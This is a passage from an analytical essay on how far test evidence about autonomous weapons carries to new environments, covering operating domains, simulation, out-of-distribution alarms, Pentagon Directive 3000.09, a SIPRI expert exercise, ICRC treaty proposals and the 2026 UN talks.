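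An earlier UNIDIR report by Holland Michel, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), distinguishes technical predictability, which is how consistently a system performs compared with its past performance, from operational predictability, which is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. The search munition from the desert example could have a stable 3 per cent chance of a false attack, and its operators would still be unable to say which vehicle it would hit. A good trial can establish technical predictability for the trial's conditions, but operational predictability also depends on knowing what is in the search area on the day of the attack, which no earlier trial can provide.

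### Declaring where a system may operate

Developers of driverless cars deal with this problem partly by declaring an operating domain, which limits self-driving to specified roads, speeds, weather and hours. A weapon's domain might be waters far from any coast, in daylight and moderate waves. The restriction makes a trial more informative because testers can sample the conditions in which crews will use the weapon.

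The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", while its definition of robustness extends to circumstances "outside intended operating conditions". A clean trial can be used to estimate reliability inside the domain but not robustness, because nobody has a complete list of outside conditions to sample from.

A domain also protects people only if someone can check that its conditions hold. A weapon can measure its position and the time, but to count the vans around a junction it must first recognise them, and its ability to do that is in doubt. Conditions may also change after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have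 scattered for cover, and the drones must either search the area for them or give up.

Such limits are harder to keep to in war than in road traffic. A driverless car that meets conditions outside its domain can usually pull over, whereas a ship under missile attack has to use whatever defences it has. The enemy can also sometimes move the fighting to places the testers did not cover.

### Simulation

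A computer simulating one combination a second would finish all 1,048,576 in about 12 days. Simulation can also include people and traffic without putting anyone in danger, so it is the only practical way to run large numbers of trials in crowded places.

Simulation results apply only to the simulated world, however. Sixty thousand simulated encounters without a failure put an upper limit of about one in 20,000 on the failure rate in the simulator. Applying that limit to the real system requires evidence that the simulator matches it to the same precision, and collecting that evidence could take as many real trials as the simulation was meant to replace. Simulated and real performance can differ widely. One network in the radar tests described earlier scored 99.9 per cent on simulated images and about 91 per cent on measured ones. Simulators also leave out whatever their designers overlooked.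 A simulator that did not model the date line would have missed the fault that crashed the F-22's computers.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a simulated drone attacks a bus in low sun, engineers can recreate the scene on a test range and check in a few trials whether the real drone does the same.

### Alarms for unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution detection software raises an alarm when incoming data do not resemble the data used in training. The system can then hold fire or ask an operator, so developers do not have to foresee every dangerous condition.

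Such alarms also have a base rate problem. If one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar scenes but also goes off in 5 per cent of familiar ones, only about 15 per cent of alarms are correct. Crews may start to ignore alarms that are mostly false.

The scenes an alarm misses may be the most dangerous, because they resemble the training data closely enough that the recogniser also gives a confident wrong answer. A civilian truck of the same model as a military one would look familiar. A check on camera images would not have helped the F-22s either, because the view does not change at the date line. Testers can measure an alarm only on the unfamiliar scenes they thought to collect, so its success rate on other unfamiliar scenes is unknown.

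An alarm also needs a safe response. In Scharre's account of Air France Flight 447, the airspeed indicators froze in bad weather in 2009, and the autopilot disengaged and handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognised the instrument failure within 11 seconds, but they then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. A person can act as a fail-safe only if the handover leaves enough time and information to understand the situation. A munition with no radio link cannot hand over control, so its only safe response is to abandon the attack.

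### Monitoring and retesting

Every use in the field adds a trial in the right environment, provided that someone later finds out what each object was, but this evidence can arrive too late. If moving a system to a new environment raises its rate of wrong attacks from one in 20,000 encounters to one in 2,000, operators will on average see about 2,000 encounters before the first wrong attack. Recording wrong labels that the crew corrected in time would give an earlier warning, because these should be more common.

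Some American projects may not have such monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Even if the ten were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a share of about 7 to 65 per cent across all the projects. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have planned that far ahead.

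Updates weaken the evidence from earlier trials, because 60,000 clean encounters with one version of a recogniser do not directly establish a limit on the next version's error rate. A team that retrained its software every 30 days to keep up with new camouflage would need 2,000 clean encounters a day to re-establish a limit of one error in 20,000 before the next update. Replaying old recordings is much cheaper and will catch the return of known mistakes, but it is a weaker test for new ones, especially if developers trained the new version on the same recordings.

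Not every change to a system justifies discarding all earlier evidence. A new colour scheme on an operator's screen gives no reason to doubt the recogniser's test results, although the crew may need to be tested again. Retraining a neural network does give reason to doubt earlier results, because it can change the network's response to any object.

The problem is greatest for systems that keep learning after deployment. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that certification describes a system at one time and under specified conditions. That description becomes less accurate as an adaptive weapon learns, and an enemy can distort the learning with misleading data. Areej is describing a future risk, since neither of the 2026 drone cases in the commentary involved a weapon that adapted to battlefield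 data.

### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, includes several of these remedies. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected in realistic environments, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The system must complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other environmental conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. After the initial operational tests, testers must check that further changes to the system have not degraded critical safety features, and the armed services must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

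Under the directive, many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its intended operating environment differs so much that the earlier approval does not cover it.

The directive does not specify how many trials are enough. It calls for a standard of testing "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, and it assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. A programme could therefore comply after 600 trials or 60,000, depending on what its reviewers accept.

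The senior review has wide exceptions. It does not cover supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as missiles, which includes the Phalanx and Patriot in their usual roles. The testing requirements still apply to these systems, but moving one to a more crowded sky does not in itself trigger the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposal had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers, so there was little evidence at that point of how strictly reviewers would treat a change of environment.

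A June 2026 order called for an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and a revised text does not appear to be public. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would protect the requirement from changes in Pentagon policy, but the requirement does not cover how many trials a weapon needs or where they should take place.

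Other decisions in 2026 favour speed. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes an October memorandum on counter-drone systems. In it, the Pentagon tells officials to reuse relevant test data and approvals for comparable decisions, and to treat delay as an operational risk. Once a system has passed a weapons safety review for a particular configuration and use, the armed services are to review it again only if a material change adds a risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the defense secretary reissued the guidance in November.

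Reusing test data makes sense for two similar desert bases. But if officials treat a desert base and a base beside a busy airport as the same use case, they will apply the desert base's low error estimate to the airport site, where it may not hold. The policy's safety therefore depends on whether officials count a change in air traffic as material.

Project Agincourt, a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, each region's commander will be able to choose a different mix, partly because operations in the Pacific and Europe differ. That fits the evidence that performance depends on where a system operates. But competitions can mislead if each entrant has only a few trials. If 20 systems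 each fail 10 per cent of the time, about seven would be expected to complete ten trials without failing. A system chosen from those seven would have been lucky, and would still fail 10 per cent of the time in service.

### Soldiers and older weapons

No army tests its soldiers in 60,000 encounters before sending them to war, and nobody has fired artillery in every combination of weather and terrain. Requiring exhaustive tests only of autonomous systems could keep a safer weapon out of use while a more dangerous one stays in service. Scharre accepts that people kill civilians and friendly troops by mistake and also commit deliberate atrocities. The useful comparison is between the new system and whatever an army would otherwise use in the same place.

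This reply is enough to reject the demand for exhaustive testing, but not to justify applying a result from one environment to another. A shell's flight depends on a few measurable factors, such as wind, temperature and propellant charge. Three factors at four levels each make only 64 combinations, and physics predicts what happens between the tested levels. A bus parked near the target may affect who is hurt, but not where the shell lands. If a weapon uses a recogniser to select its target, the bus can also change what the weapon attacks.

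People also learn from limited experience and make serious errors in new surroundings, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But armies have long experience of how people fail, and a soldier who meets something strange can stop and reconsider the task. Scharre describes autonomous systems as brittle because they cannot step outside their instructions in this way. A flaw missed in a short trial also matters more in software, because every copy has it.

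In a direct comparison, testers would show crews and software the same scenes from the intended environment and count the wrong attacks by each. If crews erred once in 10,000 encounters and software once in 20,000, testers would need almost half a million encounters for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials could still reveal a tenfold difference, or show that both do badly in the same conditions.

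## Expert and legal judgement: where such systems may be used

Commanders have to decide where to use a weapon long before anyone has collected half a million trial encounters. They rely on engineers, lawyers and experienced officers, who study the same tests and accidents but ask different questions. If a munition recognises 85 per cent of tanks in clear weather, an engineer asks what it does the rest of the time, a lawyer asks whether the user could foresee everything it might attack, and an officer asks what other weapon could do the job.

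These experts also have to judge how much risk is acceptable, which no trial can measure. Most start from three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, so experts who accept all three can still disagree about where a weapon is safe enough to use.

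### Three kinds of control

In June 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in holding a two-day workshop on human control of autonomous weapons. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, drew on it to describe the main problem. Something in the environment triggers the weapon, so its user does not choose or know the exact target, time or place of an attack. They recommend a combination of three kinds of control to reduce this unpredictability or compensate for it:

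- Controls on the weapon's parameters limit its types of target, its time and area of operation and its effects, and provide a way to deactivate it.
- Controls on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
- Controls through human supervision let someone watch the weapon and intervene.

In the search model, the first two limits could greatly reduce the chance of a false attack. With one false target per square kilometre, the munition in the earlier table had a 25 per cent chance of a false attack over 50 square kilometres. Limiting the search to 10 square kilometres lowers that to 6 per cent, provided the real target is inside the smaller area. A narrower target list that removes nine-tenths of the false targets lowers it to 3 per cent over the full 50 square kilometres. Applying both limits lowers it to 0.6 per cent. Keeping civilians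 out also reduces the number of false targets and makes a stray shot less likely to hurt anyone.

Supervision can stop a wrong engagement or prevent the next one, but it does not make the software err less often. It compensates poorly for those errors when engagements follow each other as quickly as the USS Gettysburg's two shots at friendly jets.

Boulanin and colleagues say that the law requires a user to have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and to be able to limit them. They attach no number to this standard. They add that ethical concerns may demand further constraints, especially on weapons used against people. Their controls therefore specify what an armed force should limit, but the force still has to use evidence about the place of use to work out how strict each limit should be.

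### Where armed forces have used these weapons

Many armed forces already apply such controls. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper updated in March 2026, reports that autonomous weapons typically attack only objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Armed forces use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are the main exception.

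The ICRC also finds that this restraint is weakening as armed forces use such weapons, for example loitering munitions, against more types of target and in more situations. It gives no count of weapons or missions for either finding, so "most" is an informed estimate. The attack in Zaporizhzhia, by a drone with no antenna to receive a supervisor's commands, is consistent with this trend.

If the ICRC is right about past practice, most of these weapons' safety record comes from simple environments. Decades of firing guns at missiles over open water provide little evidence of how a drone would behave over a town.

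In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain why older defences such as the Phalanx raised fewer legal and ethical concerns. A static weapon can strike only within a known area. An operator beside it can see conditions change and switch it off. Its target profile is simple, such as a projectile in the sky, so the operator can more easily understand what will trigger it. Mobile weapons with complex recognition software lack these advantages, so Kayser and Pletsch call for limits on how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate.

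The argument is convincing about what an operator can understand but weaker about identifying targets. Patriot batteries in Iraq stayed on the ground near their crews, and their main targets were missiles, yet they shot down two friendly aircraft. A fixed position limits the area a weapon can strike, but friendly aircraft can still fly through that area.

### Two imaginary munitions

In January 2024 SIPRI asked a group of experts to judge two imaginary loitering munitions. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) thanks 22 participants, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents. For each munition, the experts first decided whether any feature or intended use was unacceptable in itself. They then read a mission description and listed the restrictions it would need.

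The organisers varied the target, the setting and the software. Alpha-100 searched an area of up to 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, usually with no radio link. Its stated accuracy was 85 per cent in open, clear conditions and 65 per cent in clutter. Alpha-500 was an updated version that used machine learning, and Beta-100 attacked people.

| Munition | Target and setting | Stated accuracy | Response |
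|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks in an unpopulated combat zone | 85% | Most tolerated it |
| Alpha-500 | Tanks in countryside between two villages | 95% | Divided over civilian presence and machine learning |
| Alpha-500, retrained | Pick-up trucks with gun turrets on a highway | 88% | All wanted much stricter controls; more than half opposed such targets altogether |
| Beta-100 | Armed soldiers in mountain trenches | 85% | Evenly divided |

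All the participants wanted more controls once the organisers said that the presence of civilians "could not be ruled out", but they disagreed about whether the weapon should still be used. Some would never use an autonomous weapon near civilians, because civilians move and an estimate of harm to them made at launch may soon be wrong. Many would accept one only if a person supervised it in real time and could intervene, which would make it no longer autonomous by SIPRI's definition. Others thought that stricter limits on time and area could be enough, or that a very valuable target could justify more risk.

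Both sides wanted users to be reasonably certain that the surroundings would not change materially after launch. They disagreed about whether anyone could be that certain in a place where civilians live.

Many participants accepted unpredictability in the system, the target or the environment if the other two were predictable. Most considered a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, if more than one was unpredictable. This rule of thumb fits the search model, which multiplies the density of false targets by the chance of attacking each one.

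The stated accuracy figures, like Maven's, came without a false alarm rate, so participants could tell little from them about the danger to civilians. Some participants noticed this omission and said their answer depended on how the munition would fail. They could accept a 15 per cent failure rate if a failed munition simply hit the ground.

Many participants also said that 85 per cent was too low in any setting, although most had tolerated Alpha-100 with that same figure. Their answers may have depended partly on whether the question drew attention to the number or to the empty battlefield. Bruun adds that most participants were lawyers, so the discussion explored legal concerns more fully than ethical ones. "About half" of the 22 participants is roughly eleven people, which is enough to show that informed people disagree but not to show how common each view is.

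### The case for binding limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons by target type, duration, area and number of strikes, and allows them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It argues that because the user does not know which object the weapon will attack, the user must make sure before activation that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. In the ICRC's view, nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

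The ICRC would allow autonomous systems to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Some civilian objects become lawful targets through their use. A civilian truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but it may stop being one when they get out. The truck looks the same in both cases, so a system that recognises trucks perfectly could still attack it unlawfully. The ICRC also considers a weapon that looks for converted utility trucks much more likely to attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks than a weapon that listens for one type of submarine is to attack a merchant ship.

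Existing law already forbids some of these attacks. The ICRC would consider an attack indiscriminate if the user activated a weapon against troop carriers where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. But governments disagree about what else the law requires, and a treaty would give them a common answer. They have already used treaties to restrict landmines, first in 1980 and more tightly in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned mines designed to be set off by people.

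Limits of time and place are also practical to verify. Engineers can build a clock and a map boundary into a weapon, and inspectors can check both, but they cannot check the weapon's error rate in a town where no one has tested it.

### The case for commanders' judgement

A fixed limit may forbid a weapon in a place where the alternative is worse. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* for letting commanders decide under existing law whether to use such a weapon. He points out that the law of war neither forbids nor expressly approves autonomy, and that under it people are responsible for their attacks, whatever weapon they use. A commander who knows enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings can lawfully decide to attack, and the weapon can then complete the attack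 within set bounds.

Work argues against compulsory supervision using the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Work warns that requiring supervision in every case could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which miss more often. Half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets.

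The United States made a similar argument at the UN in 2023 against banning autonomous weapons wherever civilians are present. When forces defend a populated area, an accurate weapon with a small warhead may endanger fewer people than a less accurate one with a large warhead. Several participants in SIPRI's exercise agreed that whether to use an autonomous weapon should depend on the available alternatives.

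Officials have also shown restraint without a treaty. Work says that LOCAAS, the American search munition, passed its tests but was never fielded. He says the Pentagon's leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. The formula also gives a higher risk for larger areas. According to Work, LOCAAS could search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. In the example with one false target per square kilometre, searching that area instead of 50 square kilometres would raise the chance of a false attack from 25 to 56 per cent.

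LOCAAS is a single case, however, and senior officials had years to consider it, while a commander under attack may have minutes. Work's own principles require a commander to have "sufficient information" about the weapon's expected performance and the presence of civilians. That information may not exist for a place where nobody has tested the weapon. Commanders also do not always know what information they lack. The crew of the Gettysburg, for example, did not know that their IFF was not working.

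### The case that better recognition will widen safe use

If recognition software improves enough, a place that is too dangerous today could become acceptable. The munition in the earlier example attacked 1 per cent of the false targets it met and had an 84 per cent chance of a false attack around a busy junction. If it attacked only one in 10,000, that chance would fall to 3 per cent, the same as the original munition's over the desert. The mathematics does not rule out such an improvement, but to demonstrate it, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters in similar surroundings without an error.

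The comparison with soldiers strengthens this case. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those mistakes. Unlike soldiers, software does not panic or tire. Work also suggests that better automatic processing of data might have prevented the USS Vincennes from shooting down an airliner. This is plausible, since the ship's computers held the airliner's correct altitude.

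The Afghan figures show that people make many mistakes, but not that software would have made fewer in the same villages. Work also says that these weapons have been safe and reliable for eight decades. Much of that record comes from what he calls "rigidly prescribed situations", so it is weak evidence about less restricted ones.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, doubts that more data will solve the problem in close ground combat. While leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire on the wrong position, wounding two Rangers, after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated that it was the enemy. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and only context can show which.

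Ramos's own error shows that people can badly misjudge context under fire, even when several sources agree. Ramos accepts that software might have changed the outcome by flagging contradictions in the information. This supports using better recognition to help soldiers, but does not settle whether it could replace them.

Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments" such as high altitude and the open ocean, and describes telling objects apart in the sky as straightforward. Detecting them is often straightforward, but the difficulty in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns was deciding whose aircraft the radar had found. Both happened in skies with little clutter but many aircraft.

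In SIPRI's exercise, machine learning raised Alpha's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent, but about half the participants still rejected the munition because users would understand less about how it chose its targets. The other half thought tight limits on time and area could compensate for this. More tests might change some of these opinions, but people who believe the law requires human judgement throughout an attack would object even to a system that made no errors.

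### Places that do not stay empty

Many of these proposals depend on finding places without civilians. Work gives the deep sea as an example. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, was anchored to the ocean floor and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. Work calls the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low because there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were.

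These are good reasons, but they concern the mine's targets as much as its surroundings. Fishing boats and neutral merchant ships could pass overhead, and they were safe only if the sonar classified them correctly. The crew of a neutral country's submarine would not have known where the mines were.

In a 1907 convention on automatic contact mines, governments set out to protect peaceful ships that shared the sea with navies at war. The ICRC notes that some of the convention's rules required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

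A weapon that searches for surface ships has a harder task than CAPTOR. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. At 30 knots, a ship could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres after ten minutes and about 2,400 after half an hour. With one fishing boat or merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the larger area would contain two or three. The missile was never used in combat, so there is no record of how it would have performed there.

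On land, civilians can enter an area within minutes. If Alpha-100's 20-square-kilometre area were a circle, its radius would be about 2.5 kilometres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could get from the edge to the centre in three minutes, and a person could walk there in half an hour. The munition could stay in the air for two hours. Participants in the exercise therefore wanted users to know about civilian movements well beyond the target area.

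In the exercise, nobody had seen civilians in the area since the war began two months earlier. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the area was watched. If civilians arrive at random, the rule of three puts the chance of an arrival during a two-hour flight below about 0.4 per cent after 60 days of continuous observation without a sighting. If drones watched for only an hour a day, the limit would be about 10 per cent, and shortening the flight to 20 minutes would lower it to under 2 per cent. But arrivals in war are often not random, and a ceasefire or an evacuation can bring hundreds of families onto an empty road at once.

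The law obliges attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack when they learn that the target is not military, but a user with no radio link to the system may never learn this. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when the user activates the system, so the user must allow in advance for every reasonably foreseeable change. Legal experts disagree about when an attack begins, and some in SIPRI's exercise thought the law permitted a delay between the user's assessment and the strike.

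Software could also look for new arrivals. Alpha-500 would deactivate if it detected a civilian object within 20 metres of a possible target. This might protect a bus beside a tank, but it would not help if the software mistook the bus for a tank. In the exercise, the original munition flew at 300 kilometres an hour and had a blast radius of three metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could get from the edge of the 20-metre circle into the blast area in just over a second. A munition at that speed would fly about 100 metres in the same time, so the software would have to keep checking until almost the moment of impact.

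Commanders can warn friendly forces to stay away, but they often cannot warn civilians. Warnings work only if they reach everyone and nobody's plans change. Neither condition was met on the night the Gettysburg fired on returning American jets.

### How far to trust agreement among experts

Experts can identify dangers that no trial included and explain which evidence should apply in a new place, but they cannot supply an error rate that has not been measured. Even if every participant in SIPRI's exercise had approved Alpha-100, its chance of attacking a tractor would still have been unknown.

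Their agreement may also be less independent than it looks. Netta Goussac, a co-author of the 2020 SIPRI and ICRC study, took part in the 2024 exercise, and Kayser and Pletsch cite the ICRC in support of their own proposals. The three reports that recommend limits on time and area are therefore not separate confirmations. Some of these sources also have institutional commitments, since PAX campaigns for a treaty and Work helped to run the department whose freedom of action the proposed principles would preserve.

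Experts who judge where an autonomous weapon may be used seldom find out whether they were right. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, so nobody knows how many false attacks its caution prevented. Weather forecasters improve partly because they can compare each forecast with the next day's weather. Weapons experts could do something similar by writing down the error rate they expect in a new place before a captive flight measures it.

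### The United Nations talks

For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed turning these judgements into rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In a draft of 18 December 2025, the convention's group of governmental experts (CCW GGE, 2025) proposed that states limit the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements of autonomous weapons, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

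The chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as weakened by pressure from states including Russia and the United States. The final version affirms the need for human judgement and control but drops all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration and area among the cuts.

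Losing the word "reliability" matters because a reliability requirement could have obliged states to show that a weapon works where they intend to use it. Before the September session, ICRC (2026) also recommended adding a ban on weapons that target people and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the CCW's review conference in November, member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,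 said a binding instrument was still possible.

For now, armed forces have to apply the general law of war, older treaties on weapons such as mines, and national policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The clause on duration and area in the December 2025 draft does not specify a number of hours or square kilometres. Even if states adopt it unchanged, each armed force will have to decide how long and how widely a weapon may search in a particular place.
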